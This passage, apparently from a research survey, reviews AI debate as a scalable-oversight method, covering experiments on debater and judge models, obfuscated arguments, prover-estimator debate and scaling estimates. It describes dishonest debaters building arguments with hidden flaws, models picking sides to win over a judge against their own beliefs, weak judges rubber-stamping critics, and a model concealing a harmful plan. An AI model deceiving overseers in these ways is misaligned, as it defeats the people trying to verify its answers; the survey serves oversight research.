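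The preference does not show that R-Debater leads people to the truth. The topics have no answer key, and all four systems argued the same side of each one, so no judge could be right or wrong. Most of the six qualities the students rated concern presentation, including emotional appeal, clarity and how the argument is arranged.

Automatic scores for factual grounding also do not explain the students' choices. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the scores were 0.627 for R-Debater, 0.631 for Agent4Debate, 0.609 for simple retrieval and 0.226 for no retrieval. Results with DeepSeek-V3 were similar, and R-Debater had a clear factual lead only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Retrieval greatly improved the factual score, but the students preferred the model with no retrieval to the one with simple retrieval. Much of R-Debater's strength seems to come from how it constructs arguments. When Li and colleagues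 removed the labelled forms of reasoning, the score for persuasiveness and rhetorical appeal fell from 0.841 to 0.371, while factual grounding fell much less, from 0.700 to 0.531.

Researchers could test truthfulness by having the same system argue for correct and incorrect answers and measuring the judge's accuracy. An archive of successful speeches could help both sides equally, which would make the debates sound better without making the judge more accurate.

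### Judges who can see everything

Kenton and colleagues compared debates with and without hidden evidence, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, the weakest.

| Task type | What the judge could see | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
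| Questions about an article (three tasks) | The question and answers, but not the article | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge (five tasks) | Everything the debaters saw | Better for GPT-3.5, no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Questions about images (one task, Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge) | Everything the debaters saw | No significant difference |

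Debate did better than consultancy on all three types, but the judge answering alone was a stronger baseline. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 are the most informative judges because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow an argument. For these judges, debate without hidden evidence gave little or no gain over answering alone.

In the article tasks, every judge did best by reading the article. A debate about a hidden text conveys only part of the text, so an overseer who can read it should do so. Kenton and colleagues also used GPQA in two forms. In one, the debaters had only the question. In the other, they also had an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which the judge could not see. The explanation gives debaters expert knowledge they can quote as evidence, which makes the task easier but removes much of what makes expert disputes hard to judge.

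Hidden evidence also affects how much a debater's skill matters. In the article tasks, stronger debaters had clearly higher Elo ratings and led judges to more correct answers. When the judge saw everything, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy depended less on who was debating. The truth advantage grew with a debater's rating, as it had for Khan and colleagues, but only in the article tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on debaters when they have no other source of information.

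A judge can fail to use the decisive point even when a debater presents it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, in which the Gemini 1.5 Pro judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, often even though the losing debater had identified the flaw in the winner's argument, so better arguments would not have fixed most of these failures.

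### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A computer can check the answers to both. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic (another copy of the same model) says whether it agrees and why. After both have argued, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge sees the same solution and the proposer's defence of it, but there is no critic.

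They scored judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. The judge sorts solutions into two classes, correct and incorrect. For each class, precision is the share of the judge's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the solutions in that class that the judge finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

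Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 75%, an F1 of 86 for correct solutions and an F1 of 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 43. A second judge approves 65 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones. Accuracy rises only to 80%, but macro-F1 rises to 73. Gains in macro-F1 can therefore look much larger than gains in accuracy.

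Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
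| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 |

The 14-point gain on code depends partly on the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With simpler instructions, the same judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, and the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 as the more reliable figure for that pairing.

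In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones. The critic gave the judge a specific reason to reject a wrong solution, such as a test input on which the program failed or a part of the grid that did not fit the proposed rule. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it, while failing to reward a correct one only slows learning.

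Giving the judge more to read does not by itself explain the gain. On code, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant that independently wrote and defended a solution. Macro-F1 did not change significantly with the larger Qwen judge and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

### What the critic knows and what the judge checks

Elasky and colleagues argue that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

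One test of the critic's advantage compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly ahead in the three pairings where debate succeeded. In the two where debate failed, it was slightly behind with gpt-oss and only 0.7 points ahead with the smaller Qwen models. In all five pairings, the debater model was more accurate when checking a solution than when solving the problem itself. A critic can be much better at checking solutions than at writing them and still offer the judge nothing, because it helps only if it can see errors that this particular judge would miss.

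An experiment with a stronger judge supports this. Elasky and colleagues gave the existing code transcripts to a judge as capable as the debaters. Its macro-F1 in consultancy was 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the original judge. In debate it scored 83.7, almost the same as the original judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

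The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. A judge who reads "this program fails when the list is empty" can trace the program with an empty list, or can treat the remark as testimony, note that the critic disagrees, and decide which speaker sounds more reliable. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Among correct verdicts, judges in the successful pairings did so in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges seem to have checked less because a critic was present.

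The evidence for this second condition is weaker. The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the study cannot separate their effects. The rates of checking also come only from correct verdicts, so they do not show how often judges checked before reaching a wrong one. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account of the project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics tend to err on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify. If so, much of the gain comes from replacing the judge's opinion with the critic's better one, and a mistaken or deceptive critic would mislead the judge.

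Checking also depends on the judge's skill, and some of the weaker judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to verify a claim. This may explain why Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no difference or made them less accurate. They suspected that weak judges were trusting their own poor reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

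Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges of full debates 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. The critic can fit nearly all of its useful knowledge into one message, at least when the debaters have not trained for longer exchanges.

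### Objections to the critic experiments

Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics in June 2026, which brought the total to eight pairings, with gains in five. In mathematics with gpt-oss, the judge scored 74.6 with debate, 68.2 with consultancy and 75.0 when it saw the solution with no arguments. Debate did no better than the solution alone, and it did better than consultancy only because the consultant's defence misled the judge and the critic counteracted this.

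Julian Michael raised two objections in the discussion below the post. One was that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly, even if they are guessing. Consultancy makes judges approve too often, so debate might score higher without helping them judge any better. Elasky and colleagues replied that guessing judges with the observed approval rates would differ by only about one point on code, where the measured gap was 14. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code, by about 11 points in each of the logic pairings, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two successful mathematics pairings. The gains are thus real but smaller than macro-F1 makes them look, as the worked example above would suggest.

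Michael also objected that this is hardly debate, since the critic may agree with the proposer. He called the set-up "a scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research should test debaters who are trying to defeat each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. Their results show how much an honest second opinion from a stronger model helps a weak judge. A critic rewarded for winning might use the same knowledge to invent plausible flaws, but these experiments did not test such a critic.

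Another limitation is that the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. A critic from another developer might catch different ones.

### Debaters who know different things

The experiments above vary how much more the debaters know than the judge. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, instead studies differences between what the two debaters know. Young proves that, in an idealised model, debate offers no gain when the debaters have identical knowledge, and that the gain grows with the useful knowledge that only one of them has.

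In the model, every possible answer is a point in a space of many dimensions. An arrow *w* of length 1 represents the standard for a good answer, and an answer scores higher the further it lies in the direction of *w*. Each debater can produce only answers in its own part of the space. The best score debater A can reach alone, *K*, is the length of the projection of *w* onto A's part.

Two debaters together can reach any answer that combines their parts. Let *η* (eta) be the length of the piece of *w* that B's knowledge adds to A's, and let A be the debater with the higher score alone. That piece is at right angles to everything A knows, so Pythagoras' theorem gives a combined score of √(*K*² + *η*²). The gain from debate is

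Δ = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*

If A alone scores 0.8 and B adds nothing new, both *η* and the gain are 0. If *η* is 0.1, the gain is only 0.006. If *η* is 0.6, the combined score is 1 and the gain is 0.2. When *η* is small compared with *K*, the gain is roughly *η*²/(2*K*), so doubling the new knowledge roughly quadruples the gain. When *η* is much larger than *K*, the gain is close to *η*.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose each debater's knowledge is a line through the centre of a sheet of paper, and the ideal answer points halfway between the lines. If the angle between the lines is *θ*, each debater alone scores cos(*θ*/2) and together they score 1, a gain of 1 − cos(*θ*/2). The gain is zero when the lines coincide, about 0.015 at 20 degrees, about 0.13 at 60 degrees, and about 0.29 at 90 degrees. Two versions of one model with slightly different training would be like lines a few degrees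 apart. A medical model and a legal model might be much further apart on a question about malpractice.

The ideal answer's halfway position matters here. If the ideal answer stays fixed instead and A scores 0.8 alone, the pair can reach a score of 1 even when B's line is only one degree from A's, on the far side from the ideal answer, because two almost identical directions are mathematically enough to reach every point on the sheet. Real debaters could hardly use such a small difference, so the formula gives an upper limit on what debate could achieve, not a prediction of what it will achieve.

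Young makes other assumptions that have the same effect: both debaters play the best possible strategies, one arrow can represent the standard for a good answer, both models represent answers in the same space, and the judge applies the standard without error. The last assumption is the most important for interpreting the result. Young's result of zero is consistent with the findings of Khan and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues that debates between copies of one model could help a judge. Their judges were fallible, and the debates helped them recognise a good answer. Young's judge already recognises every good answer, so a debate can help only by producing a better one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that self-play debate is useless for oversight.

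Young also shows how competition can prevent debaters from pooling what they know. Suppose the best answer needs a contribution from both debaters and is worth 1, while the answer they reach if neither contributes is worth 0.7. Each debater also earns a bonus for arguing its own position instead of contributing. If the bonus is below 0.3, the debater who speaks first does better by contributing, and the second follows. If it is above 0.3, both debaters argue their own positions, and the judge gets the answer worth 0.7. The pressure to win that makes debaters expose each other's errors can therefore also discourage them from building an answer that neither could give alone. No experiment described here has tested this prediction with debaters trained on different material.

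### As the gap between debaters and judge widens

Overseers will eventually have to judge debaters much more capable than themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues) estimates how well oversight would work as that gap grows. The study measured models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. It measured their skill at debating and judging by the results of debates. It used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four datasets, including QuALITY and PrOntoQA.

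Models with higher general ratings were better judges on three of the four datasets, but they were not better at misleading a judge as debaters. The study attributes this to the adversarial format, in which two stronger debaters limit each other's influence. These results suggest that the judge's ability matters more than the debaters', and that two extremely persuasive debaters will not necessarily mislead a competent judge. On the fourth dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, neither judging nor debating skill changed much with general ability.

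The study then extended its fitted lines to a 400-point gap in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. It allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one that then oversees the next. Every stage must succeed, so two stages with a 70% chance each would both succeed 49% of the time. With the best number of stages, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games, which involved finding a hidden saboteur, detecting malicious code and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

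Debate's apparent lead comes mostly from the rules. A judge who flips a coin picks the right side of a debate half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games. At 51.7%, debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing. The estimate is also for a gap of 400 points, well beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

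## Whether a false position is harder to defend

A model trained by debate will learn to tell the truth only if telling the truth is the better way to win. Irving and colleagues expect it to be, because they think a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Their argument has three premises: a false answer contradicts something, the opponent can find the contradiction, and the judge can recognise it when the opponent points it out. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters had higher Elo ratings when they defended the correct answer, so all three premises seem to hold at once fairly often for questions about stories. The ratings cannot show which premise would fail first on harder questions.

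### How a lie can survive

Irving and colleagues illustrate the argument with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They argue about which animal it shows, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs a second lie to protect the first, and Alice can test each new lie against the picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

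A false position is harder to defend when the debater has to commit to it. In the handwritten-digit experiment with six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the honest player's win rate fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. A language model can similarly change its story if its wording is vague. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, propose cross-examination as a remedy. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot pick whichever meaning has become convenient.

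Debaters cannot always show evidence that contradicts a false answer. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody can reveal the coin. In simulations that involve chance, a dishonest debater can also choose random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely result, so the opponent has no wrong step to point to.

Even if a false position contains a contradiction, the opponent has to find it. Self-play matches the debaters in ability but also gives them the same blind spots. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". An opponent may know that a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument for it goes wrong.

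Judges can also fail, partly because of belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes. Judges must also follow a rule that is unnatural for people. To keep debates short, they should give the win to a debater who shows that one of the opponent's points is misleading, even if the debater doesn't answer the others. If the opponent makes one moving point and one dull one, a judge may see the dull one refuted and still side with the opponent because of the moving one.

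As *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) summarizes it, debate gives a model a reason to be truthful if the model knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. A model learns this from winning and losing debates, so it is not enough for the truth to have an advantage on average. If, for example, true answers win 70% of debates overall but false answers win 60% of debates about medical statistics, a debater that can choose its answers does best by lying about that topic and telling the truth about everything else.

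### Lies and honest mistakes

A lie is a false claim that the speaker disbelieves. A model that misreads a story and sincerely defends the wrong answer is mistaken, not lying. Experiments with an answer key count every defence of a wrong answer as a lie, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish lies from mistakes.

Debate can correct a model's honest mistakes if false positions lose because the evidence is against them. But if they lose because models argue badly for what they disbelieve, debate will favour whatever the models believe, including their mistakes. Debate would still be useful then, because Barnes and Christiano worry mainly about a model that knows its plan will do harm and does not say so. Drawing out the model's beliefs would expose the plan, though debate's answers would be no more accurate than those beliefs.

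*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied belief separately by using questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 300 questions five times and then answered reworded versions. Carro and colleagues treated a stable answer as a belief and kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent.

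Before a debate or consultancy, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote each description to clash with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not have this character and was instructed to be objective. The models often chose the side that the described judge would prefer, but rarely chose against their belief when they had no description. A debater that is allowed to choose its side may therefore choose the one it expects to win, even if it does not believe it.

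The models then debated one another, each arguing both for and against its beliefs. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed, and consultants also won more often on that side. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another model, GPT-5-chat, also compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Debaters also attacked their opponents more when they argued against their own beliefs.

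### How better arguments can lose

The two results are compatible because the models had different tasks. Haiku read a whole debate and decided which position was right, while GPT-5-chat compared particular qualities of isolated arguments. A debater with a weak case may argue it more thoroughly than one with a strong case and still lose. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation based on how people lie, though they are unsure whether it applies to language models. People find lying mentally demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, which a reader can mistake for quality. GPT-5-chat also rated how well an argument used evidence, with no independent check on whether the evidence was true.

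Haiku's own opinions probably explain more. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same position about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The figure was 78% in consultancy, and the lowest possible is 50%. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Because the verdicts varied so little, better arguments could have changed few of them.

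This makes it hard to attribute the difference in Elo ratings to the debaters' beliefs. Some of the dilemmas have an answer that almost everyone would accept, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they do not have. If the debaters and the judge all think the trainer should not, whichever debater argues the opposite will probably lose. The loss then counts as evidence that models argue less persuasively against their beliefs, even if they argue equally well on both sides. Swapping the debaters' positions makes the comparison between two models fair, but does not solve this problem, because the same position is unpopular whichever model defends it.

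The experiment therefore shows that models win more often when they defend what they believe, but it does not show that disbelief weakens their arguments. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree with each other, and some judges who hold each view. It would also need a better way to identify beliefs, since Carro and colleagues call their method "relatively weak".

### Assigned and chosen sides

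Irving and colleagues consider the debaters' freedom to choose their answers a safety feature, because the rules do not require anyone to fool the judge. Experiments that assign one debater a wrong answer remove that freedom.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen itself, with open debate, in which one debater does the same and the other defends the opposing answer. They reused transcripts from sessions with assigned answers instead of running new ones. For consultancy, they kept the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's own answer, and for debate, they marked the debater whose assigned answer matched. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the questions about articles, 84% of the text questions without hidden evidence, and 71% of the questions about images.

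When the consultant had no opponent, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it had one, they rejected wrong answers much more often but also rejected a few more correct ones. Because the model was usually right, rejecting more wrong answers did not raise overall accuracy. On the article questions, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate.

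A hypothetical example shows why debate could still be better for training. Out of 100 answers, 84 are correct and 16 are wrong. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of both kinds and is right on about 77 questions. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and is right on about 75. Consultancy has the higher accuracy, but it rewards correct and wrong answers equally often, so the model has no reason to prefer correct ones. The same is true if the judge accepts every answer, even though that judge would be right on 84 questions. Debate rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones.

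Wrong answers that matched the consultant's own view fooled judges more often than wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge struggles with them too. A model may also argue better for a mistake it believes. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

### Is forced advocacy a fair comparison?

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy, because making a consultant defend a random answer weakens consultancy unnecessarily. In Roger's version, the model is trained to choose an answer and argue for it, and its reward is the judge's confidence in that answer. After training, the developer accepts whatever answer the model chooses.

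If a model can argue more convincingly for the correct answer to a question than for the false one, and correctly predicts this, it gets more reward by giving the correct answer, even if it is otherwise inclined to deceive.

Roger also describes a case in which open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but a judge's reaction to any one argument varies with a standard deviation five times as large as that average difference. A judge who compares one true argument with one false argument will choose the true one only about 56% of the time. A model trained on many such verdicts could learn that true arguments receive slightly more reward on average, and then argue for the true answer every time. A model that is free to choose its side can also work through a calculation in front of the judge before committing to an answer, whereas if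 its side is fixed in advance, the calculation may prove it wrong.

In a reply below the post, a researcher from the earlier consultancy experiments defended the random assignment. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. If the consultant is right only half the time, it is easier to see how much the judge learns from the arguments. The researcher added that debate training can also let a model choose its answer, so debate would gain the same benefits. Roger accepted that the 50/50 version was useful for measuring how much the judge learns. Random assignment thus underrates consultancy as a way of getting answers, but it remains reasonable for that measurement.

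In another reply, a commenter challenged the assumption that truth is more convincing when nobody argues the other side. The commenter could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept whichever one they saw. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. How convincing an argument is therefore depends on the protocol, so *c* could exceed *f* in debate but not in consultancy. If the false argument is at least as convincing in consultancy, a deceptive consultant that can choose its side can mislead the judge on every question, whereas a coin flip would give the correct answer half the time.

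Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but thought only experiments could show where the difference begins to matter. Kenton and colleagues did not train any models, so their results do not settle this. Roger commented on their paper that it is still unclear whether a model's best strategy is to argue for what it believes once training rewards it for being convincing. The models that switched sides to suit an imaginary judge suggest that it may not be.

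### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles, using physics questions about topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. The debaters had to break each answer into smaller claims, and the next round was about one of those claims. Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few wrong steps that neither side can locate.

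A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater shows that it is not prime, using a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably do so could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains an error, without saying where.

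Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find the error in the factoring argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound. In the physics debates, they found no such difference that would expose the dishonest argument. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then repeats this with more claims. After enough repetitions, some of the claims will be false, and the debater can use them to support almost anything.

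Checking random steps does little to help a judge tell a flawed argument from a sound one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 98% chance of missing the error. A sound argument of the same length would also pass. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably fine and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere.

Obfuscated arguments are a serious objection because most of the case for debate still holds when they occur. The false answer contradicts something, the honest debater knows that it does, and the judge would recognise the error if someone pointed to it, but nobody can. The honest debater also cannot always win by explaining the real reason for the correct answer, because an expert may rely on concepts and intuitions that would take thousands of steps to justify to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*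 similarly argues that reasoning short enough for one AI to check may become infeasibly long when written out for a person.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Their evidence is strongest for debates with a strict structure. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters had many simpler tricks, so it was less clear how much they gained from using arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

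### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing who has to find the flaw. In the older format, the critic has to pick out the false step. In theirs, the critic only estimates how likely each step is to be true, and the debater who made the argument has to show that the estimates are wrong. The debate works like this:

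1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her argument into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too high or too low, she gains when his new estimates support her and loses when they do not. The amount depends on the size of the discrepancy.
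5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2, starting from the probability Bob gave it. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Alice also earns a small opening reward if Bob's first probability favours her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice can recover at the end what she lost earlier to false estimates.

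Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true but that exactly one is false, so the argument fails. Alice then has to profit from his 90% estimates. If she picks a subclaim and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. On average she gains nothing, so Bob beats the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

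An honest Alice can win if two conditions hold. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*. A smaller *ρ* (rho) means a more stable argument.

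In one of their examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives *ρ* = 4. A proof with ten essential steps is more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could fail up to 10% of the time, so *ρ* = 10.

Fragile arguments require more computation because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the argument splits into smaller parts. With five splits, that is about 1/4,000 when *ρ* = 4 and 1/1,000,000 when *ρ* = 10. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough for such small differences to matter, and greater accuracy takes more computation. The bound on his computation also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

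The guarantee against false arguments does not depend on stability. Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average payoff even if her argument is unstable and nobody can solve its parts. To keep out false answers, the protocol also lets true answers lose when their only arguments are unstable, so the truth has an advantage only when a stable argument supports it.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised proof appeared in July 2026. The theorem shows that for any fixed Alice there is a suitable Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does, but not that training will find him. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly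 change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and was more enthusiastic about experiments.

### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on questions from QuALITY. They started with a small Llama model of one billion parameters and later tried versions with three and eight billion. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and checked the final subclaims. After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts. After every fifth batch, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

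Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its calibration showed no steady improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. The larger versions did not clearly do better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the story.

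Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, but their results do not rule out scale as the full explanation. A prover that cannot break a claim into relevant parts is not yet capable enough for the incentives to guide it. They acknowledge that small models and limited computing power probably contributed; training the eight-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days.

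They also say that their results do not refute the theory. Their debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol can defeat an obfuscated argument. They recommend first training an estimator to give reliable probabilities, and only then testing it on long arguments that contain a known, hidden error.

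## Fine-tuning debaters to win, with and without an opponent

Training hardly changed Guan and Hou's prover and estimator, but simpler forms of debate training have made debaters win more often. Comparing models trained with and without an opponent helps to show whether they win by finding better evidence or by learning what a particular judge will let pass.

### Learning from examples

The simplest way to fine-tune a debater is to train it to imitate good debates. Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, using human debates collected by Michael and colleagues. The model's context window held only about 4,000 tokens, so they shortened the stories for training and tested the debater on shorter articles from the magazine Slate. Its Elo rating was between those of GPT-3.5-Turbo without fine-tuning and Claude 2.0. Putting example debates in the prompt helped even less. Eight debates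 with the winner marked improved Claude 2.1 slightly, but far less than best-of-8 sampling did. With 32 debates, it did worse than with none.

Imitation teaches a model what debaters say, but doesn't compare speeches that worked with ones that didn't. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds that comparison by training the model on pairs of texts written for the same purpose, shifting its weights to make the preferred text more likely relative to the other.

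In *SAD*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their dataset contains 392,822 dialogues on 20,619 topics. Annotators labelled each contribution with the side it takes and the strategies it uses, such as analogy or causal reasoning. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models to continue the dialogues on an assigned side. Five graduate students with debating experience rated the persuasiveness of some of the continuations from 1 to 3, and GPT-4.1 rated them on a longer scale.

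| Model | Rated by | Before fine-tuning | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | People | 1.33 | not rated | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 | 2.79 | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | People | 1.46 | not rated | 1.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 3.88 |

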